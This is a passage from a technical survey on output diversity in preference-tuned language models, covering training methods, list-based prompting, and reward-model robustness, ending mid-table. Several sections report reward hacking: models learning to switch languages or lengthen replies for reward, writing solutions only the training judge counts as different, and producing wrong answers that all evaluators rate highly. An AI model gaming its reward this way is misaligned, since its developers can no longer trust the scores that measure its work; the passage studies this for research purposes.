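Sinha et al. and GX-Chen et al. both tested their methods on searching for potential drug molecules, using rewards from the same source and the same baseline program, REINVENT. On one task, Sinha et al.'s inverse probability scaling raised the number of high-scoring molecules from 418 to 1,580, and GX-Chen et al.'s MARA raised it from 1,614 to 1,796. The result with inverse probability scaling is slightly below MARA's baseline, so we can't tell from these papers which correction is better.

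Sinha and colleagues' paper includes no experiments on open-ended chat, and the method would need changes to work there. If all 16 responses to a request are worded differently, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, so every reward grows by the same factor, and GRPO's normalization cancels that factor. For the method to have any effect, the developer would first have to decide which responses count as the same answer.

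### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

Soft preference learning avoids that decision. This is the name that Slocum and colleagues give to their split of the KL penalty, with weight α on entropy and β on cross-entropy. Ordinary RLHF sets the two equal. Raising α alone gives the optimum

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{R(y)/\alpha} \propto \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

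The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities one token at a time, which can change the ranking of complete texts. Suppose a model begins with X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time. After X it continues in one of two ways, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and after Y it has only one continuation. The three texts then have probabilities of 42%, 18% and 40%. Token-level sampling at a temperature of 2 changes these to 33%, 22% and 45%, so the Y text becomes the most likely. A whole-response temperature of 2 gives 38%, 25% and 37%, which preserves the order.

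Slocum and colleagues illustrate the difference with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. Both DPO stories they print are about a Dr. Amelia and her father. Token-level sampling at a temperature of 1.4 added variety, but some stories broke down into strings that aren't words. Soft preference learning at a whole-response temperature of 2 added a similar amount of variety with much less damage to the text.

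They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and report a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO achieved with token-level temperature. The best settings lay between ordinary training and α = 1, where the model would reproduce the raters' proportions. Quality fell at high values of α. At β = 0.1, a temperature of 2 means α = 0.2. With an 80/20 split among raters, the model then still favors the majority's answer by about 1,000 to 1, so in practice the method reduces collapse but strong majorities still dominate.

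A modest change can still matter when the model makes several attempts at a problem. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates work. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, a model at the DPO optimum uses coordinates in 1.7% of attempts and has a 24% chance of using them at least once in 16 attempts. At α = 0.2, these figures rise to 12% and 86%. Consistent with this, the paper reports higher accuracy on difficult mathematics problems when the model could make repeated attempts.

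### Paying for difference directly

A developer can also add a term to the reward for how much a response differs from others, but this risks rewarding nonsense, which differs from everything. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Tianjian Li and colleagues introduced DARLING, a method that guards against this by multiplying quality by difference. Suppose nonsense scores 0.1 for quality and 1.0 for difference, while a good but common river metaphor scores 0.8 and 0.2. Adding the scores would give the nonsense a higher reward, 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them gives the metaphor a higher one, 0.16 to 0.10.

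Curiosity-driven RLHF (2025) borrows an older idea from reinforcement learning. A small network predicts the language model's next internal state as the model writes, and the model receives a bonus when the prediction error is large. The bonus shrinks as the network learns to predict a pattern, so in principle a model could keep earning it by moving from one pattern to another during training, with little variety among its responses at any one time.

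In mode-conditioned training, from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the model writes six responses to the same prompt, each under a different instruction, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The role numbers are arbitrary. Each response's reward is based on its embedding distance from the most similar of the other five. If five responses are about rivers and one is about a glacier, the glacier response gets the full reward and the river responses get almost none, because each has a close neighbour. Using the average distance would have given all five river responses some reward for their distance from the glacier response.

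A response earns this reward only if it meets a quality threshold. The developer scores five responses from the original model and sets the threshold somewhat above the lowest score. A below-average response can still pass if the threshold is low enough. Separate penalties discourage excessive length and switching into another language, which the model otherwise learned to do to earn the reward. After training, the user can supply role numbers to get a varied set of answers, or leave them out to get the model's standard behaviour.

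| Method | What counts as different | How quality enters |
|---|---|---|
| DivPO | Low probability, rare words or a judge's choice | Score bands for the preferred and rejected responses |
| DARLING | A learned measure of difference in meaning | Multiplied by the difference |
| Curiosity-driven RLHF | Text that a predictor network fails to anticipate | Added to the novelty bonus |
| Mode-conditioned training | Embedding distance from the closest of five other responses | A gate on the difference reward, plus a quality reward |

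When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the mode-conditioned version of Qwen3-8B produced 40 different shades, while the original produced 18. *Forty Shades of Blue* also compares the method with DivPO and DARLING on the same base model. The table shows results from two of its tests. NoveltyBench is a set of open-ended requests, and in PreScience the model proposes a future paper based on a list of earlier ones. Each cell gives embedding distance, then quality.

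| Training | NoveltyBench | PreScience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.224 / 4.58 | 0.155 / 4.25 |
| DARLING | 0.281 / 5.24 | 0.541 / 2.33 |
| DivPO | 0.380 / 4.87 | 0.233 / 3.96 |
| Mode-conditioned | 0.470 / 5.47 | 0.176 / 3.96 |

On NoveltyBench, mode-conditioned training beat the other methods on both quality and variety. On PreScience, DivPO reached the same quality with more variety. The distance between DARLING's outputs on PreScience came with a collapse in quality, but researchers behind a competing method trained this version, so the result is weak evidence of how well DARLING can perform.

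The paper uses another comparison to claim that it beats every baseline on both variety and quality. It plots the variety of answers to open-ended prompts, with role numbers, against accuracy on general tests such as GSM8K, without role numbers. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, which shows that training did not damage the model's ordinary abilities, but these tests don't measure the quality of the varied answers.

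Some of the distances also look suspiciously large. When the model reasoned before answering, the average embedding distance between its answers to one prompt reached 0.909. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of 0.11, or a distance of 0.89, between responses to unrelated prompts. The comparison is rough because embedding models differ, but answers that far apart may have little to do with the question. Quality on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39 in this setting.

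One sample prompt gave similar results. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles named six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. These are real books, but few lists of the greatest novels include them, and the repeated "night" in their titles suggests that the roles share a habit of their own.

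### Different words, same idea

Mode-conditioned training rewards embedding distance, so gains on that measure partly reflect what the model was trained to do. On open-ended prompts, embedding distance rose from 0.132 to 0.482, while the score from a separate classifier of whether responses differ in meaning rose only from 0.400 to 0.472. If a model can earn a diversity reward by rewording one idea, training will tend to reinforce rewording.

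In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics, where it is fairly easy to tell a different method from different wording. They counted two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions used different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. People labelled 80 pairs of solutions and agreed with one another on 80% of them. GPT-5.2's judgments matched the final labels on 85%.

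Standard measures did badly by comparison. Correct solutions to a problem share much of their text whatever the method, which hides real differences. Small rewordings, such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0, were also enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart on these measures than solutions with different approaches.

Lee and colleagues then trained two Qwen2.5 models with ordinary GRPO and with methods that reward variety. DQO rewards embedding distance, and DIVER rewards either different text or different equations. The table gives the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions.

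| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, text | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Models trained with any of the methods used fewer approaches than the untrained model, and on the larger model all three diversity rewards did worse than GRPO, which has no such reward. DIVER maintained the variety it rewarded, but 80.6% of the later gain in textual variety came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

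Lee and colleagues rewarded variety of approach directly. They had an open model from the Qwen3.5 family group the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and gave larger rewards to solutions in smaller groups. By that judge's count, the number of approaches fell 18% from the untrained model's level. When GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, did the counting, the number fell 38%, to 1.43, well below the 1.79 for GRPO. The model had learned to write solutions that only the training judge classified as different.

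These experiments cover one subject and fairly small models, and they didn't include DivPO, DARLING or mode-conditioned training. Still, mode-conditioned training relies on the same kind of signal as DQO, and DARLING's learned measure is closer to a judge, so a model may learn its blind spots. MARA and soft preference learning don't compare responses, but both spread probability over texts, and a new text may not contain a new idea. MARA's chat results fit the objection in that wording became more varied but embedding distance didn't recover, although the number of kinds of answer did rise. The objection doesn't apply to the DivPO persona result, because two different first names are different answers by any measure.

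### Letting a program decide what is different

Inverse probability scaling also avoids this problem on HypoSpace, where a program can check whether two explanations are the same. d'Aliberti and colleagues built a larger test on this principle, called ModeBench. It contains five kinds of problem with many correct answers, such as colouring a graph or choosing ingredients under constraints. Its checker determines whether an answer is correct and which solution it gives. ModeBench measures variety as one minus the collision probability, the chance that two correct answers give the same solution, so rewording an answer doesn't change the score.

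By this measure, training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three standard algorithms reduced variety in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leading commercial models already produced little variety. On the third level of graph problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings.

Their remedy is to store one example of each correct solution the model finds during training. The model then trains on the stored solutions equally often, alongside its normal updates. A solution found once gets as much training as one found a thousand times, so it can't disappear just because the model has stopped sampling it. In effect, the developer adds a round of imitation training that uses the model's own solutions instead of varied human answers.

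With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the best version increased the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 90% compared with a standard algorithm, and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Replay gives the model extra training on correct answers, which probably explains much of the gain in accuracy. When d'Aliberti and colleagues instead replayed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, average accuracy was about the same but variety was lower, so weighting solutions equally contributes to variety. The other diversity methods tested helped with only some kinds of problem. A strong KL penalty also preserved variety but usually lowered accuracy. It did better than replay on two kinds of problem where the original model's answers were already varied.

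Replay can preserve only solutions the model has already found, and it needs an exact test of whether two solutions are the same. For metaphors and stories, a developer would have to use a classifier or a judge instead, and the model could learn to exploit it, as it did in the mathematics experiment. Human readers, or a second judge not used in training, would at least reveal such exploitation.

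## Prompting tests on finished models

Unlike the training methods above, prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it can help show whether tuning erased the missing answers or only hid them. Suppose a tuned model always compares time to a river. If it writes a good glacier metaphor when the user rewords the request, tuning had only made that metaphor very unlikely as a reply to the original prompt. If no reasonable prompt produces one, tuning has in effect erased it. A prompt that works is more informative than one that fails, because another prompt might have succeeded.

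### One request for five answers

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues follow their account of typicality bias with a prompting method of the same name. The user asks the model to write five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. They tested this on up to ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 30 responses to each prompt and measured average embedding distance, shown here multiplied by 100.

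| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, in separate conversations | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One answer, then "another" in the same conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| A plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Asking for five answers with probabilities gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of separate requests. A plain list without probabilities provided 66% of that gain for poems, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. The benefit of adding probabilities also depended on the model. On poems, GPT-4.1's diversity score was 10.6 with either separate requests or a plain list, and 15.2 with probabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher with a plain list (26.8) than with probabilities (26.0).

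Human raters saw less benefit from plain lists on two of the three tasks. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories averaged 2.74 for separate requests, 2.76 for a plain list and 3.06 for a list with probabilities. Poems averaged 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. Jokes averaged 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so the plain list provided nearly all the gain. This study used one model per task and only ten topics, so we can't tell from it how far the pattern generalizes.

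When questions had a known set of short answers, such as the US states, asking for probabilities improved little on asking for a plain list. Across 40 such questions, 100 responses covered 10% of the correct answers with separate requests, 64% with plain lists and 67% with probabilities.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found no consistent advantage in asking models to give probabilities with their answers. They asked models to list every valid answer they could and scored the distinct answers by quality, as a percentage of the best possible total. With 50 answers to each of 92 open-ended prompts, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with a plain list and 8.7% with probabilities, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10.0% and 9.2%. Both models scored almost the same with the original Verbalized Sampling instructions as with a matching plain version. Most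 of the reliable gain therefore seems to come from asking for several answers together.

### What the extra variety costs

Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score quality out of 100. Asking for probabilities lowered the average compared with separate requests, from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems, from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and from 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes. Scores for some models fell further. GPT-4.1's poems, for example, dropped from 68.6 to 63.7. Having the models reason first raised the average for poems to 64.7.

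Asking for probabilities did not lower factual accuracy. On 300 short questions, the models' top answer was correct 32.9% of the time with probabilities and 31.0% with separate requests. Six models refused 97.5% of 353 harmful requests when asked for probabilities and 98.2% when asked directly, a difference that Zhang and colleagues report as not statistically significant.

Longer lists give more variety but tend to lower the quality of the answers. For a model picked at random from the 18 that Liu and colleagues tested, listing all the answers instead of giving one per request raised the number of distinct answers among 50 from 13.7 to 27.8. It also lowered the average reward model score from 4.9 to 3.7, and answers later in the list tended to be worse. On another set of prompts, the listed answers were about two-thirds shorter. Someone who wants one polished story may therefore do better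 asking for just one.

### How much of the base model's variety returned

Zhang and colleagues also compared training stages of Tulu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1 70B. The base model's diversity score was 22.5. With separate requests, the score fell to 5.3 after DPO, while Verbalized Sampling kept it near 15.

The paper describes this as recovering 66.8% of the base model's diversity, meaning the final score was about two-thirds of the base model's. Separate requests already scored 24% of the base model's level, so the prompt restored about 56% of the lost diversity.

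That is good evidence that tuning had hidden varied answers rather than erased them. It doesn't show that the base model's distribution returned, because a list can score well if its items don't repeat. If five metaphors appear equally often in a list, their average distance is the same whether the base model gave them equal probabilities or made one much more likely than the others.

### Why a list can escape the collapse

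Asking for a list is a form of negatively correlated sampling, as in the candidate-set experiments. Separate answers depend only on the prompt *x*, while each answer in a list also depends on the earlier ones:

$$P_{\text{separate}} = \prod_{i=1}^{5} \pi(y_i \mid x), \qquad P_{\text{list}} = \prod_{i=1}^{5} \pi(y_i \mid x_{\text{list}}, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

If a model gives the river metaphor 95% of the time, five separate requests will all return it 77% of the time. In a list, a second river metaphor would repeat the first, which should make the model more likely to write about something else.

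Zhang and colleagues explain the method by imagining a completely collapsed model, which has only one possible reply to each prompt. It always gives the same joke when asked for one and the same list when asked for five, but a program that picks evenly from the list still gets five different jokes. If the list includes probabilities, the program can pick in those proportions instead. The paper proves that this procedure could reproduce the base model's distribution exactly. The proof assumes a reply with the right probabilities in it, so it doesn't show that a tuned model will write one.

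When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state 100 times, it said California 95 times and gave only two different states. With Verbalized Sampling, they asked five times for a list of 20 states, and the answers included California five times and 20 different states in total. If each list named 20 different states, all five must have named the same 20, so the states varied within each list but not from one list to the next.

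### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether answers to separate requests matched an exact target distribution. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose a number from 1 to 5 with equal probability. The model gave the same number in 94.3% of calls, although a fair draw would give each number about 20% of the time. On five targets with unequal probabilities, one answer made up at least 98% of calls.

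For example, when the prompt specified A with 70% probability and B with 30%, the model always answered A. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it switched to B. The instruction evidently affected the answer, but the model gave the more likely option every time.

GPT-4o matched target distributions much better when it described the whole distribution in one reply than when it gave one draw at a time. Jang and colleagues measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. Eight ways of asking for one draw at a time had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for a list of example draws or a table of probabilities reduced the error to 0.03. However, the researchers defined these targets, so a model could describe them by doing little more than copying the prompt.

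Their survey experiment is a better test because the model had to supply the percentages itself. For 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, GPT-4o either answered separately as each of 100 simulated people or estimated the population's answers in one reply. The average error was 0.46 with simulated people and 0.22 with the single estimate. When the researchers asked a simulated person the same question 50 times, the answer never changed for 57% of the person-question pairs. The single-reply estimates were statistically indistinguishable from those of Verbalized Sampling on these questions.

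The model therefore retained information about how people differ that was missing from its separate answers. But an error of 0.22 is still substantial, and estimating the spread of public opinion is a different ability from writing varied stories.

The same study gives some evidence on which training stages make sampling less accurate. In the OLMo 2 family, the average error on five artificial targets was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. DPO added slightly more error than SFT. In a Mistral model tuned without RLHF, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45, so the problem can arise without preference tuning. Base models were also unreliable samplers. All three that Jang and colleagues compared with their tuned versions failed on both of the unequal five-option targets.

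### Why temperature doesn't repair it

If the logits (the scores behind the probabilities) of two possible next tokens differ by a gap *g*, sampling at temperature *T* gives odds of

$$\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = e^{g/T}$$

The gaps between GPT-4o's top two options ranged from 3.75 to over 16. A gap of 14 gives odds of about 1.2 million to 1 at the usual temperature of 1, and about 1,100 to 1 at 2, the highest setting OpenAI allows. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of 14/ln(7/3), or about 16.5.

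Removing the limit wouldn't solve the problem, because raising the temperature also makes every irrelevant token more likely. If 50,000 other tokens each have a logit 20 below the top one, then at a temperature of 1 they are together about 10,000 times less likely than the top answer. At 16.5, the two intended answers together appear in only about one in 10,000 replies, and the rest are noise. Janus saw similar incoherence in text-davinci-002.

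Temperature also never changes which option is more likely. If the model favours the option that should appear 30% of the time, no temperature can produce the right split. An even split between two options with different logits would require an infinite temperature.

### Can prompting repair collapse at all?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 experiments that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". Their test was narrower than this conclusion, which seems to contradict the results for lists. They suppressed the reasoning step and compared final answers from separate requests, but did not try a list prompt. Suppressing the reasoning changes what the model writes before an answer, but the model still generates each answer from the same prompt, with none of the other answers in its context.

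Both results can therefore be true, because training can make a model give much the same answer each time it is asked and still leave it able to write varied answers in one reply. A list prompt draws out that variety but doesn't change how the model answers single requests. If the user goes back to asking for one US state at a time, Claude 4 Sonnet will presumably go back to California.

Varying the prompts can also make separate answers more diverse. Jang and colleagues randomly reordered the survey options, reworded the questions and moved the description of the simulated person. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra requests. Changing only spacing, punctuation and an opening phrase had little effect. The improvement was partial, but it is further evidence that some of the missing variety was hidden.

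### Are the stated probabilities right?

Whether the stated probabilities are accurate depends on what they are supposed to describe. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five separate requests for a coffee joke all returned one about a mugging. When asked for a list of jokes with probabilities, the model gave five other jokes, with values from 7% to 18%. Those numbers can't be the tuned model's chances of telling each joke when someone asks for one. They might approximate the base model's chances, but the example doesn't show whether they do.

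The researchers compared the probabilities for US states with how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities had a KL divergence of 0.139 from those frequencies, compared with 0.438 for a plain list that gave every state equal weight. They call this a toy task. How often web pages mention a state may also differ from how often people would name it when asked for a state.

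Calibration has been studied more widely for confidence in factual answers, where it is often poor. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were too confident. Asking for several guesses with probabilities reduced the error. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) found that probabilities estimated by counting repeated answers were better calibrated than stated ones for GPT-4.1-mini, but more overconfident for GPT-5.4-nano.

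### People who ask once

Someone who asks for one joke still gets the usual joke. An application could request five in the background and show one at random, but this would require generating more text and make the user wait longer. If it always showed the first joke or the one with the highest stated probability, much of the variety could disappear again. And if every request produced the same list, all users would see jokes from the same set of five.

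Zhang and colleagues used this approach to simulate people deciding how much to give to charity. At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies and a program picked one. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations was 0.390 with direct prompting and 0.246 when the program used the probabilities the model stated. It fell to 0.198 when the program picked each reply with equal probability and the model chose how many to write. Because the number of replies also differed, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the probabilities. The test also measures how closely simulated donors resemble real ones, so it is weak evidence about whether a person who wants one good answer would prefer a random choice from five.

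## Tests of robustness

Variety directly helps someone who asks for five metaphors, but it may or may not make a model more robust. The effect may differ between strong optimization against the reward model, inputs unlike the training data, and harmful requests. Most of the tests below vary the feedback or the reward model but rarely measure how varied the tuned model's answers are, so they are better evidence about diverse feedback than about diverse outputs.

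### When the score rises and quality falls

Developers fit a reward model to a limited number of choices, so it scores some responses too highly. Early in training, making high-scoring responses more likely usually improves the language model. Later, the language model increasingly produces responses that score well because of the reward model's errors. The reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, a form of reward hacking. The model whose stories all led to a wedding party is an extreme case.

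Selection alone can inflate reward scores. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 equally good responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest of the 1,000 errors is on average 3.24 standard deviations above zero. The chosen response's score is then about 1.6 points too high.

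To detect overoptimization, researchers need a measure of quality that training doesn't use. They often substitute a large "gold" reward model for human judges and optimize the language model against a smaller reward model. If the gold score falls while the smaller model's score rises, the language model is exploiting the smaller model's errors.

*PIRA* (2025) divides earlier remedies into two groups. One group limits how far the language model can move from its starting point, as the KL penalty does, but this may also prevent useful improvements. The other is meant to make the reward model more reliable, for example by combining several reward models.

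### Combining several reward models

An ensemble of reward models helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each member's score is the true quality plus an error that all members share and an error of its own. If the shared errors have standard deviation σ_c and the individual errors are independent with standard deviation σ_e, the average of k members has an error of

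$$\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}}$$

With σ_c = 0.3 and σ_e = 0.4, a single member has the error of 0.5 used above. Averaging five members reduces the error to 0.35 and the winner's excess score from 1.6 to 1.1 points. Even an unlimited number of members would leave an excess of almost 1.0, because averaging can't remove the shared error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between members can reveal their individual errors, but not an error they all make.

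In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine reward models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n tests with 25% of the training labels corrupted, averaging still led to overoptimization, while the two more cautious rules did not. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

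Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles of reward models that had different pretraining seeds. The ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalized better. Both kinds beat individual reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member.

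Greater variety among the reward models therefore caused at least part of the gain. However, this variety isn't diverse feedback in the sense used here, because the models can differ even when the raters, criteria and candidates stay the same. If raters share a preference for familiar text, every reward model can learn it from their choices.

Later work has reduced the compute that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three small output layers on one shared network reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes newer designs that send each response to specialized subnetworks, though these generally take more compute to run.

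Using several evaluators can still fail when they share the same errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics using other models' evaluations instead of known answers. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but after extended training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, just as with one evaluator. The model had apparently learned to produce wrong answers that all the evaluators rated highly.

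Preventing reward hacking doesn't automatically make outputs varied. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses separate mechanisms for the two goals. To increase variety, it amplifies the rewards of high-quality images that differ from the others.

### Keeping the vote share

Ensembles usually leave the recorded votes unchanged. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared training on the share of raters who preferred each response with training on the majority's choice alone.

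With vote shares, a 60/40 split gives the reward gap of 0.41 calculated earlier. A majority label records the same vote as 100%, so the fit keeps improving as the gap grows. As expected, the models trained on majority labels had larger reward gaps.

Fang and colleagues used these reward models to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Vote shares and majority labels gave similar results in best-of-n selection. Under PPO, the gold score soon fell with majority labels, but the researchers report no such quick decline with vote shares.

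This tests the effect of keeping disagreement fairly directly, because the comparisons and the type of reward model were the same. But smaller reward gaps have the same effect as a larger β, so the benefit may come partly from weaker optimization. Choosing the best β separately for each reward model would help distinguish the two explanations.

The paper's own method gives each response a distribution of rewards, with mean r and standard deviation s. The predicted share of raters who prefer A to B is

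$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Preferences alone can't determine both quantities. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted votes unchanged.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two labels for each response, which record whether its quality passes a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 50% chance of passing the high one. Its quality must then have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. If the chance of passing the low bar were 97.7% instead, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 1, indicating less disagreement.

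The resulting reward models did better than the others in best-of-n selection and stayed stable under PPO. Scoring each response by a low percentile of its reward distribution also improved the gold scores in best-of-n. For example, at the 10th percentile, a response with mean 1 and standard deviation 2 gets −1.56, while one with mean 0.8 gets a higher score, 0.16, because its standard deviation is only 0.5.

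However, the extra labels came from an outside reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges. The other reward models in the comparison did not receive these labels, which could explain much of the improvement. A better control would give an ordinary Bradley–Terry model the same quality labels. The labels also came from a single score per response, so the learned spread may partly reflect how hard that score is to predict rather than how much people disagree.

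A low percentile could also make answers less varied. If people are divided between the river and glacier metaphors, both lose points for the disagreement, and a third that nobody minds may win almost every time. The gold scores can't be used to detect this loss of variety because they measure only average quality.

### Discounting unreliable raters

Raters may also disagree because some make mistakes. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every comparison has one correct answer and that each rater gives it with some probability η. Training alternates between estimating which votes are correct and updating both the language model and the estimates of the raters' reliability.

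If the language model currently gives a rater's choice a probability p of being the better response, the estimated chance that the vote is correct is

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

If a rater with η = 0.9 chooses the glacier when p is 0.2, then w is 0.69, and training still treats the vote mainly as evidence for the glacier. If the rater's η is 0.6 instead, w is 0.27, and training treats the same vote mainly as evidence for the river.

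The method then sets each rater's η to the average w of that rater's votes. This can penalize a consistent minority, because the calculation is the same for a careless rater and for one who sincerely prefers glaciers. If the first rater always makes choices with p = 0.2 and the language model doesn't change, w falls from 0.69 to 0.36 and then to 0.12 over three rounds.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, and on data without rater identities, where they estimated a single reliability for all the labels. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model. Each cell gives the figure for ordinary DPO first, then the figure for DPO with RE-PO.

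| Training data | Reliability estimates | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | One for each of 227 raters | 28.8% → 31.8% | 36.7% → 41.1% |
| Data based on UltraFeedback | One for all labels | 28.5% → 35.5% | 40.8% → 44.1% |

The improvement on MultiPref persisted with a different judge model. But RE-PO also helped when it had no information about who had voted, so the MultiPref result doesn't show that modeling individual raters caused the improvement. A direct test would be to train RE-PO on MultiPref with a single reliability value shared by all raters.

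The size of the gain also depended on the settings. With Mistral on the UltraFeedback data, the chosen starting reliability and update speed gave 35.5%, while the alternatives in the paper gave 30.1% to 33.4%.

These results concern how well the method tolerates bad labels. Such tolerance could make a reward more reliable under strong optimization, but Cao and colleagues did not test that by optimizing progressively harder. In their controlled experiment, they added errors to the labels, and the method accurately recovered each simulated rater's reliability, but they did not simulate raters with different values.

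### From ten raters to a hundred

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, varied the number of raters directly. People compared short recordings of movement from simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual robot run. The researchers trained reward models on choices from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. They then trained controllers on the learned rewards and measured performance with the simulator's own score, so they didn't need a gold reward model.

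As the number of raters grew, performance fell sharply for a reward model with a single encoder, which combines information about the robot's states and actions. PrefMoE, which has four such encoders and a network that sets the weight of each, performed about equally well with any number of raters. The two models scored nearly the same with ten raters, but with a hundred, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 on the running tasks and the single-encoder model averaged 77.4.

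More varied raters made the single-encoder reward model worse, even though the amount of data stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues explain that a single encoder has to compromise between conflicting criteria, while several encoders can specialize. For example, they suggest that one may have learned to judge stability and another forward progress.

However, PrefMoE can't represent every disagreement. It computes the weights from the recording alone, so each recording still gets one score regardless of the rater. If half the raters prefer A because it is faster and half prefer B because it is steadier, PrefMoE must make the same prediction for both groups, just like the single-encoder model. Its advantage must come from applying different criteria to different recordings, coping better with noise, or having more capacity.

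Another experiment supports the noise explanation. With an additional 30% of the labels flipped at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original performance and the single-encoder model kept 74%. Random flips don't represent anyone's preferences, so PrefMoE may tolerate a larger pool partly because it tolerates noise. Comparing PrefMoE with a single encoder that has as many parameters as its four encoders combined would test whether capacity matters.

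Yuan and colleagues also argue that extra encoders help only when raters truly differ. They cite a simple maze where they say the single-encoder model narrowly won, but PrefMoE has the higher score there in their results table, 65.1 to 60.4. In any case, the experiment doesn't establish that a language model would respond the same way to a larger rater pool.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Kirk and colleagues tested models on inputs unlike their training data, for example by training them to summarize Reddit posts and then testing them on news articles. RLHF generalized better than SFT, and its advantage tended to grow as the test inputs became less like the training data, but its outputs were less varied. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, similarly describes RLHF models as generalizing well to new prompts while having low-entropy outputs.

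The two results are compatible. Suppose that, given a news article, an SFT model writes a good summary 70% of the time and makes several kinds of mistake the rest of the time. An RLHF model that writes much the same good summary 90% of the time is more reliable but less varied. The comparison can't show whether the loss of variety caused the improvement, because RLHF also uses preference data and a different objective.

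Diverse feedback might still help a reward model judge unfamiliar responses. Fang and colleagues trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on comparisons from two other collections, RewardBench and PPE-P. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each of two training sets.

| Training set | Test | Vote shares | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
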